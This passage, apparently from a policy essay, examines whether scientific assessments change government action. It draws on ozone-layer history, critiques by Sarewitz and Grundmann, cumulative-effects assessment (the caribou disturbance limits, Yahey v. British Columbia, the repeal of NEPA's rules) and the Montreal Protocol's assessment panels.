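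Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, recalled that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought strong controls were possible. If he was right, the bargain that looks obvious in Sunstein's table was not obvious at the time. Public alarm does not fully explain the change either. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems.

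This reply is persuasive about the benefits of controlling CFCs but less so about the costs, which fell because companies such as DuPont made progress on substitutes. Learning the payoffs can also weaken the case for action. Research produced the estimate that Kyoto would prevent only 0.03°C of warming, which gave the United States a reason to stay out. Even an accurate assessment is unlikely to persuade a country to act when most of the harm will fall on others.

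The loss of human influence might in one respect be easier to address than climate change, because a country that keeps its courts and elections dependent on its own citizens gets most of the benefit itself, whereas a country that cuts emissions shares the benefit with the world. But keeping that dependence could also harm a country badly if its rivals automate faster. Nobody has reliable figures for the benefit or the harm, so a panel might be able to teach governments something about their own interests.

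### Facts and values

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts that research can settle a dispute between people who want different things. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that nature is so complicated that every side can find sound evidence for its position. Climate change, for example, involves energy, farming, public health and land use, and experts on each can produce correct findings that point towards different policies. He calls this an "excess of objectivity", and removing biased or careless research would not solve it.

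One of Sarewitz's examples is genetically modified maize. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from engineered crops had spread into native Mexican varieties. A crop geneticist dismissed the paper as worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes spread between plants accepted that it had flaws but thought half of it was well supported. Each applied the standards of their own discipline, and Sarewitz thinks those standards carry values because they affect which risks a scientist takes seriously.

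He also argues that uncertainty often grows as the political stakes rise. For more than a decade, research sponsored by the US Department of Energy estimated that water flowed through Yucca Mountain, the department's proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Outside bodies pushed the department to drill a tunnel. After tests on the rock inside, seven independent experts gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres. In 2002, politicians approved the next step towards building the store, even though the science was less certain than before.

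Sarewitz contrasts such disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. He imagines giving the count to a team of statisticians, engineers and psychologists. They would have disagreed about what counted as a vote, and each position would have favoured one candidate or the other. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true total, and most people accepted the result. He concludes that politicians should first argue openly about values and then ask scientists how to reach the goals they have chosen.

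His nuclear example can also support the opposite view. The early agreement about Yucca Mountain was probably wrong, and wider scrutiny exposed the error, so the growing uncertainty showed that people had learned something. An assessment panel can also make it harder to pick convenient findings, because its authors have to weigh evidence from several disciplines together.

Another of Sarewitz's examples has held up better. In 2004, climate sceptics could still cite satellite data that seemed to show the lower atmosphere warming more slowly than the surface. He predicted that resolving the discrepancy would settle nothing. In 2006, a US government assessment traced much of the discrepancy to errors in the satellite and balloon records, but the political dispute continued.

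Sarewitz accepts that some controversies, including the one over climate, exist only because scientists discovered the problem. His argument therefore allows that a panel could warn people about a harm, but gives little reason to expect them to agree on what to do. The same would apply to human influence. Two ministers could accept every figure in a report on automated welfare offices and still disagree about whether faster payments justify having fewer officials who can be held to account.

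### Rules without consensus

Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist at the University of Nottingham, argues in *Ozone and climate* that governments did not need a scientific consensus before taking ambitious action, contrary to what the founders of the IPCC assumed. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, and governments agreed by treaty in 1987 to halve CFC use. Grundmann notes in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, did not report until the following year. He says the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but did not agree on the cause. Sunstein says it named CFCs as the main cause of the hole over Antarctica, but in either case the treaty preceded the report. Comparable rules did not follow the scientific consensus on climate change.

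Grundmann explains the difference using the distinction between tame and wicked problems, which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973. A tame problem has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. A wicked problem, such as crime or poor education, has no agreed end point, so governments can only manage it. Ozone depletion was tame because five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, substitutes were becoming available, and success meant returning chlorine in the atmosphere to its earlier level. Climate change is wicked because greenhouse gases come from nearly all economic activity and people disagree about how much warming is acceptable. The loss of human influence also looks wicked by this standard.

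But governments that acted before there was a consensus still drew on expert warnings. In 1977 the US Congress allowed the EPA to regulate substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The agency could not have applied that test without scientists' predictions. Grundmann himself describes how Rowland, Molina and others campaigned for a ban, and he studies such advocates in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002). *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) likewise describes the ozone treaties as precautions taken before the proof was conclusive. A participant whom Gibson (2015) quotes on a University of Nottingham blog thought policy had kept up fairly well with scientific understanding, but he acknowledged that Rowland's circle found it very slow.

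Grundmann makes a good case that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong rules, but that does not make scientific advice useless. If he is right, a panel that waits for agreement before it warns anyone may miss its best chance to influence policy. His argument about climate is weaker. Emissions have risen since 1990 despite the IPCC's reports, but that alone does not show how much they would have risen without the reports.

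### Reports in place of action

A more cynical worry is that governments commission reports to put off other action. A study costs little, offends few voters and suggests that someone is dealing with the problem. In the 1970s, CFC manufacturers argued that a year's delay would do no harm and that costly rules should wait for more research. In the talks before the Montreal Protocol, the European Community wanted to "wait and learn".

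Climate policy offers clearer examples. The 1992 UN climate convention mostly required countries to gather information and set out broad aspirations, because the United States had resisted binding limits. After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, his administration mostly collected emissions data and encouraged further research. Sarewitz calculated that the federal government was spending about four times as much on basic climate research as on renewable energy research. It spent $25 billion on climate research in the 20 years to 2010, and Slate's *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) described the political dispute as more bitter than ever.

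The regular schedule that makes the IPCC attractive could make delays worse. A minister who wants to put off action can always wait for the next report, and if reports come every six years, she may have left office before it appears.

Still, a report replaces action only if the government would otherwise have acted. Given the Senate's vote in 1997, the likely alternative to research was doing nothing. Modest agreements can also lead to stronger ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but it created the framework in which governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol two years later. A panel could reduce the danger that its reports replace action by saying which questions are settled well enough for a decision and which answers further research might change. Ministers could then no longer claim to be waiting for the science, and would have to defend their inaction on other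 grounds, which is what Sarewitz wants.

### What would count against the sceptics

A minister's speech that cites a panel is weak evidence of the panel's influence, since governments often quote experts to support decisions they have already made. A change in a government's position soon after an assessment would be stronger evidence, provided the cost of acting, the available technology and the party in power stayed much the same. Internal documents showing that officials had revised their view of the national interest because of the assessment would be better still. The interest-based account would be even harder to defend if countries repeatedly accepted real costs to prevent harm that an assessment had shown would fall mostly on other countries.

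Sarewitz's argument would be weaker if opponents in a bitter dispute stopped contesting the facts after a panel reported and then reached a settlement. The most useful evidence against Grundmann would be that governments tightened rules after successive assessments, especially if they left similar but unassessed pollutants alone. To test the worry about delay, researchers would need to compare governments that commissioned reports with similar ones that did not, and see which adopted rules sooner.

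Evidence that an assessment changed policy is hard to find because other possible causes tend to occur around the same time. In 1986 scientists completed a major review of the ozone layer, researchers were investigating the newly discovered hole over Antarctica, and American companies were making progress on substitutes for CFCs. Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later, and any of these developments could have contributed to it.

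## The case for tying assessment to permits: cumulative-effects assessment

Even if a scientific report alone rarely moves a government to act, it may still be worth writing if the law requires an official to use it before a particular decision. Cumulative-effects assessment is the main attempt to arrange this. When a company applies to build a mine, a road or a power station, the reviewer must estimate the combined effect of the project and everything else acting on the same river, forest or herd. New England's marshes had no such safeguard. The assessment goes to the official deciding on the permit, whereas a panel reports every few years to governments in general.

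The United States wrote this duty into its regulations in 1978, and Canada has required such assessments in federal reviews since 1995, so both countries have long experience with its results.

### How the method works

Peter Duinker, an environmental scientist at Dalhousie University, and Lorne Greig, a consultant, illustrate the method in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006) with a hypothetical company that wants to build a power plant on a riverbank. The plant's intake would trap fish and its outflow would warm the water. Factories upstream may already pollute the river, and anglers crowd it every weekend.

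The assessor starts by choosing what to protect, in this case the fish population. Canadian scientists call this a valued ecosystem component, a term they adopted in the early 1980s because earlier reviews had tried to cover every environmental value and had covered few of them properly. Because the assessment starts from the fish, it covers the combined effect of all human activity on them, whereas a conventional review covers only the effect of the plant.

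The assessor next sets the boundaries and the baseline. The boundaries should include the whole stretch of river that the fish population uses and enough years for slow changes to appear. The baseline is the state against which the assessor measures change, for example the population before the first factory opened. The assessor then lists the past, present and foreseeable actions that affect the fish, estimates their combined effect, and compares the total with a threshold beyond which the population might not recover. Finally, an official decides whether to approve the plant, refuse it or attach conditions. She might require the company to cool its waste water, or require the factories upstream to cut their pollution to leave room for the plant.

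The standard American definition of "cumulative impact" comes from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality (1978), an office that advises the president, issued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the term means the impact of an action when added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", no matter which agency or person undertakes them. Such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time. An agency therefore could not leave out an action because a private company or another department was responsible for it. It had to consider future actions only if they were "reasonably foreseeable", so it did not have to guess at everything that anyone might one day build.

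The phrase "when added to" can mislead because effects are not always additive. If two water intakes each kill 1,000 fish a year, together they kill about 2,000. But suppose, as Duinker and Greig do, that fish in a stream show no detectable harm as long as 30% of its flow remains in dry periods. One project that takes 40% of the flow and another that takes 35% would each be harmless alone. Together they take 75% and devastate the fish, because the harm goes from undetectable to severe once total withdrawals pass 70%. A reviewer who assumed that a harmless project cannot contribute to cumulative harm would approve both.

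Different kinds of stress can also interact. Polluted water may make fish less able to cope with heat, so that the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Other effects partly cancel out, or one hides another. Duinker and Greig once helped sort cumulative effects into such types, but later found the labels unhelpful because they made cumulative effects seem like a special category. Fish live with every stress at once, so Duinker and Greig think that in most places cumulative effects are the only ones worth assessing.

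### A limit for caribou

Canada has a numerical limit of the kind the method needs, which protects boreal caribou. About 34,000 of these caribou live at low densities in the old conifer forests of the north. Loggers and oil companies harm them mostly indirectly, by increasing the threat from wolves. Cleared land grows back as young forest that feeds moose and deer, which feed more wolves. Roads and seismic lines, the narrow strips that survey crews cut when looking for oil and gas, help the wolves reach the caribou.

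Researchers compared 24 study areas and found that herds gained fewer young where more of the land was disturbed (Government of Canada, *Science summary*). Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal environment department, used this relationship to set its limit, which requires at least 65% of nearly every range (the area one local population occupies) to be undisturbed. *When is habitat recovered* (DeMars 2025) restates the rule for counting disturbed land, which includes everything within 500 metres of a road, well or clearing and any forest that has burned in the past 40 years.

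Because of the 500-metre margin, a road 10 kilometres long and 10 metres wide counts as about 10 square kilometres, though it covers only a tenth of one. A second, parallel road 200 metres away adds only about 2 square kilometres, because the rule counts overlapping land once. How much a project adds therefore depends on where other people have already built.

Suppose 30% of a 10,000-square-kilometre range is already disturbed, and each new project disturbs another 100 square kilometres, or 1% of the range.

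| | Disturbed | Undisturbed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| After the first project | 31% | 69% | Yes |
| After the fifth project | 35% | 65% | Yes, with no room left |
| After the sixth project | 36% | 64% | No |

Each of the six applicants can truthfully write that its project affects 1% of the range, so a reviewer who considers each project alone has no reason to refuse any of them. An official with a running total can refuse the sixth, move it to land that others have already disturbed, or require the company to restore 100 square kilometres first. Restoration is slow, because the Government of Canada's *Defining habitat restoration of boreal caribou* estimates that cleared land takes decades to become the mature forest that caribou need. Burned land also counts toward the limit, so if 300 square kilometres burn one summer, the third project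 crosses the limit instead of the sixth.

The limit also reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Environment and Climate Change Canada estimates that a population with 65% of its range undisturbed has a 60% chance of sustaining itself, and so a 40% chance of failing to. The government acknowledges in its paper on restoration that there is no true ecological threshold, so the herd's prospects don't suddenly worsen when the undisturbed share falls from 65% to 64%. Biologists can estimate how the odds change as disturbance increases, but they cannot show that a 40% risk of losing a herd is acceptable. To improve the odds, a government would have to leave more forest undisturbed.

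A single figure for the whole country is also fairly crude. *Science to inform policy*, a study that tested the limit in two contrasting landscapes, found that fire reduced the number of surviving calves only a quarter to a third as much as human disturbance did. Its scenarios suggested that Alberta's Little Smoky herd, whose range is heavily industrialized, would need at least 68% undisturbed habitat. In northern Saskatchewan, where nearly all the disturbance comes from fire, the department estimates that a herd has a 71% chance of sustaining itself with only 40% undisturbed. It therefore set a lower limit there but wants human disturbance to stay at or below 5% of the range.

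According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's progress report *Caribou (Rangifer tarandus) Boreal population* (2024), only 21 of the 51 ranges had enough undisturbed habitat to meet the limit. Total disturbance had risen in 30 ranges, fallen in 14 and stayed about the same in seven. None of the 12 ranges in Alberta met the limit, and the province's agreement with the federal government gives the herds 50 to 100 years to become self-sustaining. Four of the Alberta herds were growing, but wildlife managers were controlling predators in three of those four ranges, so caribou counts alone would make the habitat look better than it is.

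The main reason for this record is that the federal government set the limit, but the provinces control most of the land and issue the permits for logging, wells and roads on it. In 2019 the federal government protected about 1.45 million hectares of caribou habitat by order, but only on land it administers. Elsewhere it has mostly relied on agreements in which provinces promise plans for each range, and many of those plans are late. Canada has good science, a published limit and regular progress reports for caribou, but in most ranges nobody has used them to stop further projects.

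### Why practice disappoints

Most ecosystems do not even have a limit. Duinker and Greig concluded in 2006 that Canadian practice had fallen so far short of its promise that it was "doing more damage than good", because the legal requirement let people believe that someone was managing cumulative effects. They based this judgement on about two decades of work in the field rather than a formal review of cases, and they give few examples. They do cite a 2001 study by Baxter and colleagues, who examined 12 Canadian assessments and found the analysis and follow-up weak.

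Duinker and Greig trace much of the trouble to making each project's developer carry out the assessment. A developer pays for the assessment to get a permit, and may fairly ask why it should study harm that other companies might do later. It may also be unable to, since competitors keep their plans confidential. At the Cheviot mine in Alberta, which Duinker and Greig mention, assessors could not get other developers' plans. Many assessors look only a few years ahead and settle on one "most likely" future. They also tend to analyse the project by itself first and add a short chapter on cumulative effects at the end. In the stream with two water users, a reviewer working in that order would have dismissed the danger before reaching the last chapter.

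Most developers also lack the means to identify thresholds, because finding out how much disturbance a population can take requires years of research over a large area. Without that research, assessors may assume that there is no threshold or that harm rises linearly with disturbance. Some consult the public instead, which can work for social values but cannot establish biological needs, such as how much water a fish requires. Duinker and Greig quote the hydrologist Robert Ziemer, who observed in 1994 that the "threshold" is often the point at which people become alarmed enough to demand action.

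Baselines cause a different problem. Duinker and Greig compare a future with the project and a future without it, both starting from present conditions. This is a sensible way to measure the project's own contribution, but unless someone also compares the total with an earlier state, assessors will treat the existing damage as normal each time. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this habit "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. If each of 20 projects destroys 5% of the forest that remains when it begins, every assessment will report a 5% loss, but only 36% of the original forest will be left. The caribou rule avoids this because it counts existing roads and clearings along with new ones.

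Even with a perfect assessment of one project, an official would have little control over the others. Duinker and Greig would move most of the work from developers to governments, which would assess whole watersheds or ecological regions, preferably as part of land-use planning, and charge developers for using the results. They would like to scrap the duty to assess cumulative effects project by project, but think that politically impossible. They admit they have no specific ideas about how governments should take on the work. Planners had already designed a framework for managing cumulative effects on the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in southern Ontario, but nobody put it into practice.

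Ten years later, in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (2016), Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker still judged understanding weak and progress slow. They thought some practitioners assessed cumulative effects only because the law required it. In a 2008 conference talk, *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment*, Greig called performance "hugely disappointing". These judgments come from a small group of colleagues and are not independent, but the caribou figures are consistent with them.

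A standing panel could maintain a baseline that does not move with each application, do the regional research that no developer will pay for, and publish a threshold for reviewers to use. The caribou limit came from a 2011 federal scientific assessment that did roughly that. But a panel could not give an official who reviews one project any power over the others.

### *Yahey v. British Columbia*

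A court eventually ruled on the combined effects of permits in north-eastern British Columbia, where the Blueberry River First Nations live amid heavy gas drilling and logging. They are party to Treaty 8, which the Crown first signed with Indigenous peoples in 1899. The Crown promised that they could continue to hunt, trap and fish, but the treaty also let the government take up land from time to time for purposes such as mining and lumbering. The province relied on that provision whenever it issued a permit. In 2015 Blueberry River sued over the permits' combined effects.

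The case shows how hard it is to challenge cumulative harm one permit at a time. Soon after suing, Blueberry River asked the court to stop the sale of some timber licences until the trial. The judge refused, partly because those few licences would make little difference to the overall harm, and said that if Blueberry River wanted a wider halt, it should ask for one openly. It later did, and the court refused that request too.

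At trial, however, Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia held in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) that the province had unjustifiably infringed the treaty. According to evidence at trial, 85% of the territory lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. She found that the province had done wrong by "permitting the cumulative impacts of industrial development to meaningfully diminish" the community's exercise of its rights. According to Hamilton and Ettinger's *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (2021), no court had previously held that the combined effects of many projects could infringe a treaty.

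Much of the argument was about the threshold for a breach. The province contended that it would breach the treaty only if Blueberry River's members had no meaningful right to hunt, trap or fish left. Burke asked whether development had significantly diminished those rights, a threshold that is reached much earlier. Under the province's test, a slow loss would not have breached the treaty until it was almost complete.

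Burke barred the province from authorising further activities that would add to the infringement, but suspended that ban for six months. She also told the two sides to negotiate. *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) describes the aim as regulatory mechanisms for managing cumulative impacts. The province did not appeal. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), an advocacy group that had followed the case from the start, read the judgment as a catalogue of "fragmentation, lack of accountability, unenforceability and delay" in the province's approach.

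In January 2023 the province and Blueberry River signed an agreement. It limits new oil and gas disturbance in the territory to 750 hectares a year, restricts development in the places that matter most to the community, and creates a $200 million fund to restore damaged land. A legal commentary from March 2023, listed on vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) page, described this and similar agreements with other First Nations as reopening land to development while minimising new disturbance. An annual limit controls how fast damage accumulates but does not cap the total. The total will fall only if restoration outpaces new development, and forests recover slowly.

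*Yahey* is the best evidence in this field that law can hold a government responsible for the combined effect of many small decisions. The claim succeeded because the treaty promised a result, so the judge had to decide only whether people could still live as the treaty said they could, not whether officials had studied the cumulative effects properly. But the ruling came six years after the claim and decades after the damage began. It also depended on the treaty, and someone without one who lives downstream of twenty lawful projects has no comparable promise to enforce.

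### The American rule and its removal

NEPA, by contrast, requires only a procedure. Federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of what they propose, but they may then go ahead with a harmful project. Congress hoped that officials who knew the consequences would make better decisions, and courts could send an agency back to consider the effects properly. The Environmental Law Reporter (1984) describes an early case in which a court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to follow the cumulative-impact rule when judging whether a project's effects were significant.

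The rule lasted 42 years, until the Council on Environmental Quality repealed the definition in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. Under the new text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies were generally supposed to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or that came at the end of a long causal chain. Many cumulative harms arise in these ways. Under President Biden, the council restored cumulative effects to the regulations in 2022 and revised the regulations again in 2024.

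The Council on Environmental Quality then rescinded its NEPA regulations altogether. In November 2024 a federal appeals court said in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the council had never had the authority to issue binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. The council had relied on a 1977 executive order by President Carter. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and directed the council to propose rescinding the regulations. The council removed them through an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect that April, and made the removal final on 8 January 2026. It had received more than 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and reported that none had changed its view of its authority.

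Between those two steps, the Supreme Court narrowed the underlying duty. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved it had studied the railway's own effects in detail, but a lower court held that it should also have examined the effects of drilling more oil in the basin and refining it elsewhere. In May 2025 all eight justices who took part disagreed. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the holding as saying that the board did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate in time or place. Judges must also defer substantially to agencies' decisions about how far a review should reach.

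The drilling and refining would have been consequences of the railway, whereas a classic cumulative effect comes from unrelated projects that harm the same thing. The ruling therefore does not abolish cumulative-effects assessment. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), two years before the council defined the term, the Supreme Court said that an agency should consider pending proposals together if their combined effects would fall on the same region. That precedent still stands. But *Seven County* gives an agency a strong argument for leaving other projects out of its assessment, and the council has encouraged agencies to use it. In non-binding guidance from September 2025, the council told agencies to look only at the "proposed action at hand" and said that they need not analyse effects from projects separate in time or place, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's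 *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* highlights another part of the ruling, which reaffirms that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. This is a problem for slow, diffuse risks, because an official who reviews one project seldom has authority over the total harm, and under American law that is now a reason not to study the total either. If ten agencies each control a tenth of the harm, each may be able to leave the other nine tenths out of its analysis.

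There were serious arguments for the removal. Justice Kavanaugh complained in his opinion that courts had turned a modest procedural requirement into a roadblock, and that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking ever longer to write ever longer statements. Some supporters of the council's rule said that opponents of development had used NEPA to hold up needed infrastructure. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presented the change as permitting reform. Critics and defenders of reviews can agree that an agency that fears a lawsuit has reason to write a long chapter on cumulative effects, but no extra reason to refuse the project.

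Federal agencies now follow their own procedures, and some may still include cumulative effects. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes this as a decentralised system. States with their own laws are not affected. California's transport department still publishes *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* because it can help with reviews under state law, but notes that the federal regulations cited in it no longer exist.

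### What makes a legal duty hold

The American rule was vulnerable because the government it constrained could remove it. A president's order created the council's power to bind other agencies, and another president's order ended it, without a vote in Congress. British Columbia could not do the same to Treaty 8 because Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982. A cumulative-effects duty in an ordinary statute would fall between these two, because a later legislature could repeal it but would have to do so in public.

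NEPA's regulations survived for decades, but they only required agencies to study cumulative harm, so an agency could accurately describe a serious harm and still approve the project. A fixed limit such as the caribou rule constrains officials more, provided that it binds the ones who issue permits. It also needs a quantity that people can count, which is a serious difficulty in applying the method to human influence.

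Fixed limits are useful because they show in advance which projects will be refused permits, but this also makes them harder to enact. If legislators vote for a limit of 65%, everyone who plans to build in a range already at 64% knows immediately that they will lose a permit, whereas no company can yet tell that it will lose one under a duty to consider cumulative effects. Alberta's long deadlines for its caribou ranges suggest that governments can respond to the resulting pressure by accepting the limit and putting off the date by which they have to meet it.

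## What assessment changed in the protection of the ozone layer

Governments brought forward their deadlines for cutting ozone-destroying CFCs, whereas Alberta gained decades to meet the limit that Canadian governments had accepted on disturbed caribou habitat. In 1987 governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and by 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all of it by 1996. Expert panels reported shortly before each tightening, which makes the ozone layer the best case for studying whether assessment affects policy. But new substitutes, the frightening discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of trade sanctions all arrived within a few years of each other, so the order of events matters in separating their effects from those of the assessments.

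### From a calculation to a ban on spray cans

In 1973 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, set out to learn what happens to CFCs after people release them. The gases barely react with anything near the ground and rain does not wash them out. Over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

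Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times before another molecule binds it. Molina and Rowland published this reasoning in *Nature* in 1974. It was a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

In June 1975 a federal task force recommended that the US government restrict CFCs by January 1978 unless a study under way at the National Academy of Sciences found less cause for concern. In September 1976 the academy estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range from 2% to 20%, and advised waiting up to two years for better measurements before regulating. Within weeks, federal agencies announced that they would go ahead with regulation. Their 1978 rules ended nearly all use of CFCs in American spray cans.

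This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because officials had said in advance which finding would lead them to act. The assessment settled whether the agencies would act, but their choice of which uses to restrict depended largely on the price of the alternatives. The academy's estimate applied to CFCs from every source, yet the agencies restricted only aerosols, the use that people could most easily give up. Pump sprays and other propellants were already on sale, many shoppers had stopped buying aerosols, and the maker of Johnson Wax had dropped CFCs from its cans in 1975. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam factories continued to use CFCs.

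### Estimates that rose and fell

The academy returned to the question three times, and its estimate of the eventual loss changed a good deal.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone if releases stayed roughly constant |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of the changes in the estimate of ozone loss came from laboratory chemistry. Shortly before the first report, researchers realised that chlorine nitrate could hold chlorine in a harmless form, which lowered the estimate. In 1977 a new measurement showed that a reaction between two other trace gases ran much faster than chemists had thought. This freed more chlorine in the models and raised the estimate. Later measurements lowered it again.

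Each report fairly summarized the chemistry known at the time, but the falling estimates of ozone loss weakened the case for further rules. In 1980 the EPA suggested a cap on all CFC production, but it did not pursue the idea under the Reagan administration. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes at about the same time. A panel that reports regularly will sometimes publish reassuring findings that turn out to be wrong, and in this case governments and companies acted on them.

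The low figure of 1984 was misleading in two ways. It was based on constant releases, but world production had begun to grow again as factories found new uses for CFCs in foams and electronics. It also came from models that left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which turned out to be very important over Antarctica. European governments had their own assessments. British assessors were more sceptical than American ones, so each side could bring a respectable report that supported its position to the negotiations.

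### One assessment in place of several

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, organised a single international review to replace these competing ones. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed to *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which came out in three volumes in early 1986 with the backing of American agencies, the European Commission and two UN bodies. It reported that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in a decade. It projected an average ozone loss of about 9% by the second half of the 21st century if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, and a larger loss if they grew.

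Edward Parson, who studies environmental law and policy, gives this review much of the credit for the talks that followed. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that it mattered because it was the only authoritative statement available, so no delegation could fall back on a national report. The review also drew attention to the effects of continued growth in CFC use, on which model results agreed more closely than on the exact ozone loss from constant emissions.

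In September 1986 the main American industry group, which had fought controls for years, announced its support for an international limit on the growth of CFCs. DuPont did the same and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies cited the science, but they also feared that the United States would act alone and leave their European rivals free to sell, because an environmental group had sued the EPA to make it decide on further rules. The review probably explains why the companies accepted that limits were coming, and the lawsuit helps explain why they wanted those limits to be international.

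The ozone hole over Antarctica is the other obvious candidate for what changed people's minds. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No assessment had predicted anything like it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, scientists later established that a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over the continent each winter. Ice clouds form in this air and amplify ozone destruction when sunlight returns in spring.

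In 1986 and 1987, chlorine from CFCs was only one of several proposed causes of the Antarctic ozone hole. Others included shifting winds and the solar cycle. Negotiators therefore agreed to leave the hole out of their deliberations, though it may well have frightened them anyway. Aircraft collected the decisive measurements, which showed ozone falling where chlorine monoxide rose, in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the results two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

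### What governments agreed in Montreal

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 froze the use of five CFCs in industrial countries at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. It also froze the use of halons, bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years to comply.

Scientists clearly influenced which chemicals the treaty covered. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, to run the same proposals through their own models. Their results agreed closely enough to show that a treaty limited to the two most common CFCs would let much of the damage continue, and negotiators widened the list.

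Governments also adopted a unit that scientists had devised, the ozone-depletion potential. It is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The treaty gives CFC-113, a solvent, a value of 0.8, so a country that stops using ten tonnes of CFC-113 can use eight more tonnes of CFC-11 and stay within the same limit. This let governments negotiate a single limit for all five CFCs, and each country could start with whichever was cheapest to replace.

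Governments knew from the science that the benefits of a cut were large, but they set its size through ordinary bargaining rather than from any model. The United States had asked for a reduction of about 95% and the European Community for little more than a freeze, and they settled near the middle. Judging by Sunstein's figures, the United States had reason to want strong controls whatever other countries did.

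### DuPont's reversal

On 4 March 1988 Richard Heckert, the chief executive of DuPont, replied to three US senators who had asked the company to stop making CFCs. He wrote that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, with more than 100 scientists, published its main findings. Its members had checked the records of ground stations one at a time to remove errors, and had found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of the United States and Europe, had fallen by 1.7% to 3% from 1969 to 1986. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

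DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had reversed its position in less than three weeks. Few episodes in environmental policy isolate the effect of an assessment so well, because the cost of substitutes, the treaty and the president all stayed the same between 4 and 24 March. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, had served on the panel and could explain to management how it had reached its result.

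Some business scholars doubt that science was the main reason DuPont changed its position. The treaty was already set to halve the company's market, CFCs earned it only a small part of its revenue, and a complete phase-out would push customers towards patented substitutes that sold for more. These points explain why DuPont could afford the change, but they explain the timing less well, since all of them had been true for months when Heckert wrote his letter.

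### How the treaty uses its panels

The Montreal Protocol is unusual because it makes assessment part of the procedure for changing the law. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

Article 2(9) allows the parties to tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990, that majority must include separate majorities of the developing and the industrial countries. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice goes out, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical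 requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it.

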